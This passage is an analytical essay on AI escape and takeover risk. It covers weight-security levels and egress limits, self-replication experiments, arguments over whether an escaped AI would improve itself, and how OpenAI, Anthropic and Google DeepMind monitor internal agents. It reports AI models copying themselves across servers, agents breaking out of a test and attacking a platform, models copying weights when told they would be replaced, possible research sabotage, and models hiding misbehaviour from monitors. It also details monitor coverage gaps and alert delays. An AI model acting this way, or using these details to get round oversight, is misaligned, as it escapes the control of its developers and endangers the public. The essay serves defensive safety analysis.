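| 46 MB/s | 6 hours |
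| 10 MB/s | 28 hours |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days |
| 1.6 kB/s | 20 years |

The last row is RAND's suggestion for SL4, which limits the data sent out over all connections combined to about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or roughly 1.6 kB/s. At SL3, RAND suggests a stricter limit of 1 percent a year, but only for machines on which researchers may run any code they like on the weights. SL5 has a fixed limit of 50 GB a month for an isolated network, including anything people carry out on disks. SL5 also includes the SL4 requirements, so the 5 percent limit still applies to the network connections, and it is the stricter of the two for any model smaller than 12 TB.

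These times are too optimistic for the defender, because a thief might settle for a compressed or incomplete copy. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size. This assumption reduces the 116 days at 100 kB/s to less than 12 days, and the 20 years at SL4 to two years.

A company with many customers can't apply a tight limit to everything it sends out. If its service produces a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day at four bytes each, it has to send about 46 MB/s. As the table shows, a 1 TB model could leave at that rate in six hours. A tight limit is therefore more practical for models that the company uses only internally, or for the machines that hold the weights if something can reduce their output before it leaves.

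Internal use can need a lot of bandwidth too. Suppose 30,000 agents each produce 100 tokens a second, an invented figure. At four bytes per token, the machines that run the model send 12 MB/s to the machines where the agents work. If the limit applies between those two groups of machines, the SL4 rate of 1.6 kB/s is enough for about four agents. RAND also allows a company to draw the boundary around a whole data centre, so that the agents can work at full speed and only their results count towards the limit. But the barrier then encloses the AI together with the accelerators and research that an improve-first AI would need to improve itself.

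Thiergart and colleagues prefer the narrower boundary and suggest ways to work within it. A company could discard a model's intermediate reasoning and send out only its answers. It could also have its best model write high-level plans inside the enclave and let weaker models outside carry them out. The second approach might also help internal control, since people can read a short plan more carefully than millions of lines of agent activity. But it would slow down research, which a company racing its rivals may not accept.

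RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and severely harm legitimate use. Who is right probably depends on where the boundary is and how much data has to cross it. RAND also warns that the method may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous, since a small file can be copied out quickly even under a strict limit.

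### Noticing a theft

An egress limit also gives the defender time to notice a theft. If data leaves at 100 kB/s and monitors discover it after a week, about 60 GB will have left, or 6 percent of a 1 TB file. On RAND's cautious assumption that a tenth of the file may be enough, the thief would have more than half of what they need. Defenders therefore have to set the limit and the speed of detection together.

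RAND's requirements for detection become stricter with each level. At SL2, the company logs every sensitive use of the weights and searches its network for stray copies. At SL3, automated systems look for unusual traffic, such as a jump in volume, very long connections, or large outputs that are not readable text. The company also regularly compares its security software with a protected reference copy to catch unauthorised changes. At SL4, hardware prevents anyone from editing the logs, and every communication has to match a known kind of legitimate use. Any other communication raises an alert, and staff must explain it.

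RAND also recommends honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake weight file that no employee has any reason to open. Any access to the file triggers an alarm. Many of the experts considered honeypots ineffective.

At SL4, RAND also asks companies to test their defences by placing software inside the protected environment that continually tries to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. If it succeeds, the isolation has a gap. RAND intended this as a test of the network, but it also closely resembles a test of self-exfiltration, with harmless software in place of the AI.

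Most of these methods monitor the data, so they work in much the same way whether a person or an AI is sending it. But companies often catch human thieves because of how they behave. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. An AI won't show signs like money troubles or a change in working hours, so to get similar warnings a company has to monitor what its agents do and how they reason.

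Defenders often fail to detect intrusions even when the attackers are human. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years, and national security experts told its researchers that the public never hears of most major state operations. The lack of known weight thefts is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

Once a copy of the weights has been stolen, the company has few good options. It can close the route the thief used, replace its encryption keys and inform the police, but nobody can recall a working copy. If the thief has only an encrypted file and the key never left the company's protected hardware, the file may be useless, which is one reason RAND wants such keys at SL4. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The company still has the same model, so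 it can study what the copy can do and warn those most at risk. It can also stop making plans that assume it has the only copy, such as a long pause for safety work.

### What developers have achieved

Outsiders know little about which levels companies have reached. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. Without knowing the limit, outsiders cannot tell whether a theft would take hours or months. Carlucci and colleagues assume that their generic developer has egress limits, hardware keys and access that needs more than one person's approval, among other measures, but warn that any real company may lack some of them. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected this to become rarer.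 Any company that allowed this would fall short of SL2.

More is known about OpenAI from the Reuters story in The Indian Express, which draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. Staff had warned since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Most of the company's code was in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three people familiar with its practices said OpenAI had also not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the closed environments in which researchers test new models.

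OpenAI replied that the shared code store contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models, that much of its most sensitive work is kept separately under strict controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026, according to one source, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. If OpenAI's account is right, the reported weaknesses concerned research secrets more than weights, but they would still be useful to an AI trying to learn how the company worked. The store's size and complexity may once have deterred human intruders, but AI agents can search it quickly.

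In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom the Justice Department accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. None of these accusations involves the theft of weights. If they are true, he is the kind of insider that SL3 should stop, and an egress limit would not have hindered him.

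In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In late October, the security firm Cathedral Systems claimed to have broken into Anthropic's systems and reached internal discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic account records. None of these reports shows that anyone took a leading model's weights, but they do show that people keep trying to steal from AI companies and sometimes get into their systems. That makes it hard to believe these companies are close to SL4 in every area.

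### Theft by people and self-exfiltration

People were behind all of these incidents, and much of RAND's list is useful only against people. Guards, background checks, phone bans and searches for hidden devices are expensive and do little against a misaligned AI, unless it needs a human accomplice. A company should pay for them to protect against spies and thieves, whether it expects an AI attempting a takeover to escape first or improve itself first.

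Isolated machines, interfaces that prevent copying, hardware egress limits and logs that nobody can edit help protect the weights against both human thieves and an AI trying to escape. The escape-first path strengthens the case for these measures, but a company that takes the threat of theft by foreign states seriously already has reason to adopt them.

Guarding against self-exfiltration therefore takes fairly little extra work. The company has to keep agents away from the machines that hold the weights, count all the agents' output towards one limit, have people rather than other agents approve changes to the barriers, and include AI in its insider programme. These steps are cheap compared with a new data centre. Their main drawback is that they slow research by restricting the agents' work every day.

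This changes the comparison between weight security and internal control. A company that has already paid for strong protection against states should count only the additional steps as the cost of guarding against escape. Those steps may be worth the money even if escape is the less dangerous path. A company still at SL2 would have to spend much more, but the risk of human theft justifies most of that spending.

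## What an escaped AI could do with the compute it can reach

Protecting the weights prevents an escape-first takeover only if an escaped copy could have survived and become strong enough to take power. In the hypothetical comparison of the two paths, weight security was the better investment if an escaped copy had more than a one in five chance of growing strong enough. Nobody has measured the real chance, but tests and estimates from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence about several of the steps involved.

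METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) about AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with first defining this danger as a separate class of threat. A rogue agent has to rent or hijack accelerators, keep people from switching it off, and run copies of itself. To become more capable, it also has to do research and train a successor.

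### Copying itself and staying alive

Tests in 2025 covered parts of the task. Air and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B, a model with public weights, copied itself to a second machine in 70 percent of attempts, but it already had access to that machine. Another benchmark, RepliBench, separately tests whether a model can obtain resources, get weights out, install them on new hardware and persist there. Given ten tries, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

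Air and colleagues, who work with the non-profit Palisade Research, then tested breaking in and copying together. They told each model to break into a server with one deliberate weakness, install a complete copy of a model there and start it. The Claude and GPT models couldn't reach their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B.

| Model | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|
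| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (public weights) | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (public weights) | 33% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. In a separate experiment, Qwen3.6-27B received one prompt on a machine in Canada and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next server without human intervention.

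*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a similar result from an isolated network. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and this one ran on a model small enough for a single GPU. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts its success rate for a full attack at about 37 percent when it had ready-made tools for the copying step. Individual attempts often failed, but the paper found that surviving copies could keep trying until one succeeded. Even at 6 percent per attempt, 38 independent attempts have a 90 percent chance of at least one success, though the defender could notice any of them.

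Security experts doubt that these results would carry over to real networks. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, who said that many of the test environments were "like soft jelly" and that even moderate monitoring could make the outcome far less alarming. He also thought that sending 100 GB across a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. This concern about size applies even more to the models that matter most for the escape-first path. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, 5 trillion parameters take up 5 TB, fifty times O'Reilly's figure.

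Most of these tests used models instructed to spread, so they measure ability, not inclination. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in realistic work settings without instructing them to replicate. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half tried to copy themselves when the work put them under pressure. This is some evidence that agents can replicate as a means to completing an ordinary task, but little evidence about scheming.

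### Running a model and training a better one

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined how little hardware a copied AI model could run on. They split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

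Their study also estimates that a network the size of Kimwolf, which hijacked more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes, could run about 133,000 copies at 15 boxes per copy. But volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the network's total computing power would equal at most about 40 H100s, a type of Nvidia accelerator for data centres. The largest AI data centres have well over 100,000 accelerators, so each has more than 2,500 times as much computing power. Even the fictional Sable has 2,000 GPUs after its escape.

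Running a copy takes much less hardware than training a better model. The table compares the two, using a hypothetical training run by a leading company on 100,000 H100s for 100 days.

| Task | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|
| Run one copy of a 27-billion-parameter model | 1 |
| Run one copy of a 122-billion-parameter model | 2 |
| Run one copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model | at least 63 |
| Do a hundredth of the training run in 100 days | 1,000 |
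| Do the whole training run in 100 days | 100,000 |

The first two rows match the hardware that Air and colleagues used. The third is the number of H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, needed to hold 5 TB of weights, not counting working memory. The fleet of TV boxes would need 2,500 days, almost seven years, to do a hundredth of the training run. In practice it would take longer, because machines that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data and home internet connections are slow.

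It is disputed whether a hundredth of leading developers' compute could be enough. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe escaped agents that acquire resources, keep improving, and become extremely dangerous only after months or years. They want strong protection against escape by the time AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with only a handful of human helpers and "little compute", defined as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training. Read literally, that allows far more than any escaped AI could get, so they probably meant less than a hundredth. They call such rapid improvement speculative and say that AI may never reach this threshold.

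An escaped AI might rent the compute that it can't get from hijacked gadgets. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, running one copy of the 5-trillion-parameter model costs about $1.1 million a year, and a hundredth of the training run costs $4.8 million. A capable AI might earn that much. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic suggested a replicator could sell its work on a freelancing site or use stolen credentials to run on commercial AI services. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* also mentions scams to get compute credits. The whole training run would cost $480 million, which is much harder to earn unnoticed.

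To catch up, the AI would need to find techniques that let a small training run match a much larger one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported that the compute needed for a given result was halving every eight months. At that pace, the whole field takes about four and a half years to cut compute a hundredfold. An escaped AI would have to do it much faster, with little hardware for experiments, or the companies would outpace it, as Greenblatt expects. Survival outside therefore looks much more plausible than catching up, at least for an AI without a state or large company behind it.

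### How long a stolen model stays special

A stolen model's abilities stay rare only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. If open models lag closed ones by twelve months, and an escaped copy needs six months to find hardware and income, it has six months left before open models catch up. After that, anyone who wants similar abilities for a crime can download an open model. The copy's earnings will probably fall too, because customers can run an equally good model at cost.

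On the Palisade test, the lag between closed and open models was short. By May 2026, an open model that fits on a single GPU did better than Claude Opus 4.5, then about six months old, and as well as GPT-5.4, then two months old, but it was far behind Claude Opus 4.6. The test covers only one skill, measured on easy targets with a few dozen runs per model, so the general lag could be longer. The lag is also counted from a closed model's public release, so an AI that escapes while its developer is still using it only internally has a head start that includes the months before release.

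Zhou and Freeman set up eight simulated Android machines and asked models to spread across them. Of the open models tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match it by the end of 2026 if past progress continues. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected in Nolan's article that the machines had no passwords and that the researchers had told the models to spread. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world.

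A short lag before open models catch up reduces the danger that one more escaped model adds, but doesn't eliminate it. A scheming AI could be dangerous because of its goals, which a downloaded model with the same skills may not share. An escaped AI can also use newer open models as tools, so its resources grow as those models improve. For the developer, a short lag means that protecting a model's weights matters most in the model's first months. Security has to continue after that because there is usually a newer model to protect.

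### Whether the AI would want a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib doubts that an AI would try to improve itself. He argues that an improved AI would threaten the original, just as a misaligned AI threatens people, because it may have different goals and would be better at achieving them.

An AI can't solve this problem simply by training the successor with the same rewards. Training often produces goals that only coincided with the reward during training. In an experiment that Salib cites, an AI was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were always more chests than keys. When researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting all the keys, although half were useless. A successor could learn the wrong goal in the same way, and its maker couldn't easily check, because the learned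 goals are spread across billions of parameters.

Salib thinks an AI would first become able to recognise this risk, then to improve itself, and last to make a successor share its goals, because each ability is harder than the one before. Most people can understand the risk, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore see the danger before it could remove it, and would hold off from improving itself. Progress would level off at that point unless people kept improving AI themselves.

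Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on their book's website. A smarter AI can reach almost any goal more easily, so they expect AIs to improve themselves if they can. Salib accepts that greater ability is useful, but disagrees with them about whether the benefit outweighs the risk of creating a rival. The answer depends on how hard it is for an AI to pass on its goals. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, puts off further training for the same reason Salib gives.

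An AI could also become stronger without changing its goals by running more copies of itself or using faster chips. Salib replies that copies might compete if each cares about its own output, and that building better hardware would take many visible actions. The second reply is weaker if the AI can rent faster machines instead of building a chip factory. Keeping notes is another easy way to improve. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a small model that left notes for later copies raised its success rate at installing itself from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent, without any change to its weights.

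An AI could also improve itself in small steps and stop if its goals begin to change. Salib answers that once the goals have changed, the new version will want to keep them, so the original has to foresee the change. Perhaps the most serious difficulty for his argument is that it requires every capable AI to be cautious. One that doesn't see the risk, or doesn't care whether its goals survive, will improve itself anyway. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate to prevent this, since at first only a few would be able to improve themselves. But an escaped copy would also have to stop the companies, whose next models may overtake it while it waits.

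Salib's argument weakens the improve-first path less. Inside a company, people decide to build the next model, and the AI can't prevent that by declining to help. It has to choose between a successor with the goals its developers chose and one whose goals it has tried to influence, and even a poor attempt may look better to it than none. It can also use the company's compute and research tools to work out how to influence those goals. The argument applies almost fully only when the AI secretly trains its own successor, because the AI could then simply refrain.

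Fear of a successor could also lead AIs to sabotage human research. Salib suggests that they might spoil data or add bugs to slow it down, partly because companies tend to stop running obsolete models. The same fear gives an AI a reason to escape. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after being told they would be replaced. If Salib is right, AIs may have more reason to escape and less reason to improve themselves afterwards.

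### Safeguards after an escape

Other companies control much of what an escaped copy needs. Cloud providers, which rent out accelerators, could check who their customers are and where their money comes from, as banks do. An AI has no legal identity, so it would need a false one, a human helper or somebody else's account. Checks on new customers wouldn't catch an AI using somebody else's account, so providers would also have to look for unusual use by existing customers.

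Such checks would do more to stop an escaped AI from improving itself than to stop it from surviving. One copy of a small model needs a single accelerator, and no provider could investigate every customer who rents one. The AI could also spread many copies over many accounts, because the copies don't have to work closely together. But training a large model works best on many accelerators in one place with fast connections between them. A check that applied only to rentals of several hundred accelerators or more would affect few ordinary customers and still cover the 1,000 in the table. It would not help if the provider belonged to a government that wanted the AI to succeed.

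An AI running on household devices would not need a cloud provider. Zhou and Freeman point out that its copies could not all be shut down from one place, but they would probably spread slowly, taking days to double in number. If they doubled every four days, one copy would become about 131,000 in 68 days. Faster spread would also be easier to detect. TechRadar reports that each newly infected device would receive files of several gigabytes, which would leave a trace in network traffic.

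Internet providers can quarantine infected customers, as they did with Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices. According to figures cited by La Nouvelle Tribune, quarantine removed 92 percent of Mirai infections in 14 days, compared with 74 percent among customers whom nobody had notified. If infections disappear at a steady rate, quarantine halves their number about every four days, and a replicating AI that doubled more slowly than that would die out. Without notification the halving time is about a week, so quarantine could stop an AI that doubles every five or six days and would otherwise keep growing. Cleaned devices can catch the infection again unless someone fixes the weakness that let it in, and many cheap devices never get an update.

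## Monitoring AI agents and accounting for compute inside the company

An AI that stays inside its developer's systems doesn't need hijacked TV boxes, a false identity or rented accelerators, because the company supplies the hardware and gives it work to do. Cloud and internet providers can't help stop it, so the developer has to know what its AI agents are doing and what its accelerators are running.

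### What monitors examine

A monitor is usually another AI model that reads a record of an agent's work and flags anything suspicious. Automatic checks then filter out some false alarms, and people look at the most serious of the remaining cases. Google DeepMind (2026) calls its monitors supervisors and describes them as trusted AI systems that constantly review a working agent's reasoning, actions and plans. Monitors are often part of a control protocol, a set procedure for deciding which of an AI's actions go ahead, which need checking first, and what happens after an alarm.

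The most direct evidence is the commands the agent runs, the code it changes and the tools it uses. But an action can look the same whatever the reason for it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent had taken the instruction to include monitoring notifications. Anyone who saw only the action could have mistaken it for an attack on the company's safeguards.

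The agent's written reasoning can help to settle such cases. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that monitoring these steps has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour. The paper warns that this effectiveness may be fragile, because different training methods or data, or simply larger models, could make the reasoning less informative. A company that relies on written reasoning therefore has to keep testing whether it is still informative.

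Monitors can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A small program called a probe searches them for patterns that tend to accompany misbehaviour. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that the lab compares this to using brain scans to read a person's thoughts or emotions. Probes need so little compute that they can run on everything a model produces, but their results are harder to interpret than a plan the model has written out.

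Network logs and similar records come from the machines around the agent and show which computers exchanged data, when, and how much. They matter most for detecting a rogue deployment inside the company, because an unmonitored copy may leave no transcript for a monitor to read but still uses machines and usually a network.

### Review before an action and after it

A monitor can review an agent's action before or after it happens. With blocking, the action waits until the monitor or a person approves it. With asynchronous or offline monitoring, the agent carries on and the monitor reads the record minutes, hours or days later.

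A 2026 risk assessment by Anthropic separates safeguards that block actions from those that monitor them. It lists weight security under blocking, alongside sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can reach), AI-assisted review of code changes, and classifiers that stop certain actions. Weight security counts as blocking because a barrier around the weights can stop a transfer without anyone having to judge the AI's intentions. Most monitoring of internal agents is asynchronous, so it can limit the damage but can't prevent the first harmful action.

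Companies don't block more actions partly because checking them takes so many people. Suppose 30,000 agents each take one action a minute, and the company holds one action in a thousand for a person to check. That makes 30 held actions a minute. If each check takes five minutes, 150 people have to be on duty around the clock. Holding one action in a hundred would take 1,500. AI reviewers can do most of the checking, but they use compute, and every false alarm still interrupts somebody's work. OpenAI also points out that safeguards of this kind limit what it can learn about how its models would behave without them.

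To decide when delay is tolerable, Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research distinguishes harm that an AI can do in a few actions from harm that takes many. The first kind mostly involves breaking what Greenblatt calls internal security invariants, which are rules that should hold at all times. For example, a monitor should watch every internal agent, models should run only on the developer's servers, and nobody should do a big training run without declaring it. An AI that breaks the most important of these rules, possibly in a single session, may have almost no constraints left. Suspicious actions of this kind should therefore sometimes wait for review, but the review has to be quick or it will hold up important projects.

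Sabotage of research and attempts to influence staff usually take many actions, and serious harm tends not to happen quickly. Greenblatt therefore accepts a substantial delay before review and lets the agent keep working in the meantime. The choice of which actions to review also matters less, because reviewers have many chances to notice the pattern.

He names two possible exceptions. Some work is so critical that a few bad actions could ruin it, but a company should be able to identify these rare cases easily and can check them more closely. Governments might also use AI in operations that cannot wait, such as a war fought with AI-controlled robots, but he expects this to be a small part of AI use if it happens at all.

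A reader of the essay objected that the number of actions a threat requires doesn't always determine how urgently it needs review. An agent might write catastrophically insecure code in a single action, but if the code rarely runs, the company has time to find the flaw. The objection seems right, which is a reason to sort threats by the time available for review as well as by the number of actions.

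| Threat | Actions needed | Time before serious damage | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an unmonitored copy | Few | Possibly minutes | Hold suspicious actions |
| Tampering with training data | Few | Until training starts | Check the data before training |
| Gradual sabotage of safety research | Many | Weeks or months | Review the whole record afterwards |

Both paths to takeover can begin with the threat in the first row, since an unmonitored copy could try to take the weights out of the company or start improving itself. The threats in the other two rows arise mainly on the improve-first path. Asynchronous monitoring suits much of that path better than it suits escape, because the damage from an escape may be irreversible by the time anyone reads the record.

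Google DeepMind measures its monitoring by coverage, recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviour caught) and time to response. If monitors cover 90 percent of activity and recognise 80 percent of the blatant violations in it, the chance of catching any one blatant violation is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. The remaining 28 percent chance of missing it is worrying if a single violation is enough for a disaster.

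Now suppose the harm takes 100 small steps, and monitors recognise each one only 5 percent of the time. The chance of catching each step is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 percent, but the chance of catching at least one of the hundred is 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰, about 99 percent. This assumes the chances are independent, but a monitor that overlooks one step may overlook the other 99 for the same reason, so the true figure could be far lower. Using several kinds of evidence helps because the same step is less likely to be missed in both a network log and a transcript.

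Response time matters because agents work fast. One that acts once a second takes 1,800 actions in half an hour. Carlucci and colleagues analysed AI companies' published safeguards and questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough. They concluded that an otherwise sound safeguard can fail because the intervention comes too late.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI has published an unusual amount about its monitoring, which changed considerably during 2026. In March, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it reviewed the work of internal coding agents after their sessions had ended. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its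 monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and hadn't applied it to every use of models with tools, but was now extending it.

A 29 October blog post describes the larger system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* summarises the system's four layers, which OpenAI numbers from zero.

| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
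| 0 | Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewing model | Recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's wider record, with the option of running code to test evidence |
| 3 | A further automated investigation | The agent's record compared with network logs, other machine data and earlier incidents |

The later layers examine less activity than the early ones but use more compute on each case. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. It also sends a random 5 percent of unflagged activity to the next layer to check what the probes miss. Two types of work skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of the most advanced models, and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

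Layer 2 has two investigators. One looks for security incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. The other looks for behaviour that deserves further research even if it poses no immediate danger. Only sensitive work, including internal Codex use, goes on to the comparison with network logs. For everything else, the security investigator can alert people directly.

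Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) gives the most detail on coverage. OpenAI's system monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI said in August might have critical cyberattack abilities. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring its leading models in all internal deployments that use tools. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reported on 22 October that METR estimated monitoring covered only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, but METR had tested the system before OpenAI expanded it.

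When paging is on, high-priority alerts at OpenAI typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Diario TI explains that false alarms keep OpenAI from using paging for all work around the clock. The company pages staff at any hour only for the training of its most advanced models. Alerts from most other work reach people during working hours, and OpenAI has turned paging off for internal Codex use.

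That last detail matters for the improve-first path, because coding agents do much of the work through which an AI could influence its successors. OpenAI's monitors examine all of this work, but people don't respond to alerts immediately. By Greenblatt's reasoning, this delay is acceptable when the threat is gradual sabotage, but much less so when an agent starts an unmonitored copy of itself.

Automatic pauses can partly make up for the absence of a person. Some critical alerts already pause the affected work during the investigation. In August, OpenAI expected its teams to pause any activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. In October, it was developing a safeguard that would do so automatically if nobody had dismissed a critical alert within that time. An automatic rule is better at night and removes the temptation to let an expensive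 training run continue while people argue about the evidence.

Two cases give some evidence of how fast the system works in practice. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, with the training run still under way. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first got out.

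Whether 18 minutes is fast enough depends on what the AI is doing. An AI sending out a 1 TB weight file at 1 GB/s would finish in about 17 minutes. With an egress limit of 10 MB/s, it would have sent only about 11 GB after 18 minutes, roughly 1 percent of the file. Under the August rules, the alert might take 30 minutes and the decision another 30, and 36 GB could leave in that hour at the same limit. A company that neglects weight security therefore also gets less protection from its monitoring. By contrast, an AI trying to influence a training run that lasts weeks gains almost nothing from an extra hour.

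All this takes a lot of compute. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference is running a trained model to produce output). The figure varies a lot between types of work. A company short of accelerators could run more agents if it monitored less, so companies will probably be more tempted to cut coverage as competition grows.

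OpenAI also tries not to teach its models to hide misconduct. If a model earns a lower reward whenever its written reasoning reveals bad behaviour, it may learn to leave the behaviour out of its reasoning instead of stopping it. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor raises an alarm during training, and keeps the example in the training data. Training can then still reward the bad behaviour, so developers need other methods to discourage it. But if the written reasoning became uninformative, the company would lose one of its best sources of evidence about every later model.

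Recall remains the least certain of the three measures. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, because nobody can count the misbehaviour that monitors missed in real work. It found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more misbehaviour than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna, though part of the advantage came from instructions it had written with Sol in mind. Diario TI notes that the October post contains no detection rates. Nearly complete coverage helps little if recall is low, so outsiders can't yet tell how well the system protects against a scheming AI.

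Independent assessors may learn more. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. They can access the monitoring systems when an evaluation requires it. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company. Their work will include assessing whether models have attempted subversion during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

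Somebody must also have the power to act on an alert. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public documents name a role that can expand an AI's deployment, but none that can restrict it. The companies may have such a restricting role without disclosing it.

### Coverage at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it describes the situation up to 15 July, so it mostly predates the expansion that followed that summer's incidents. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of the computing clusters where the company does its most sensitive work. In the Risk Report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings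 from "very low" to "low".

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use involving its leading models. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor that training. Like OpenAI, it designed this monitoring to avoid rewarding models for evading detection.

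Anthropic was also building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls address one way people can start a rogue deployment, which is by skipping safety steps. If every request to run a model has to pass through a system that applies the safeguards, employees no longer have to remember to switch them on.

Fortune reports that the plans Google DeepMind set out in June 2026 sort threats into three groups. "Loss of control" includes a hidden, unmonitored deployment inside the company, "work sabotage" includes quietly degrading safety research, and "direct harm" includes exfiltrating weights. The plans therefore treat threats from both takeover paths as problems for the same monitoring system. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the company may review lower-risk actions afterwards, while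 higher-risk ones may need blocking in real time. Greenblatt's advice is similar, but he sorts actions by how quickly and in how few steps they could cause a disaster.

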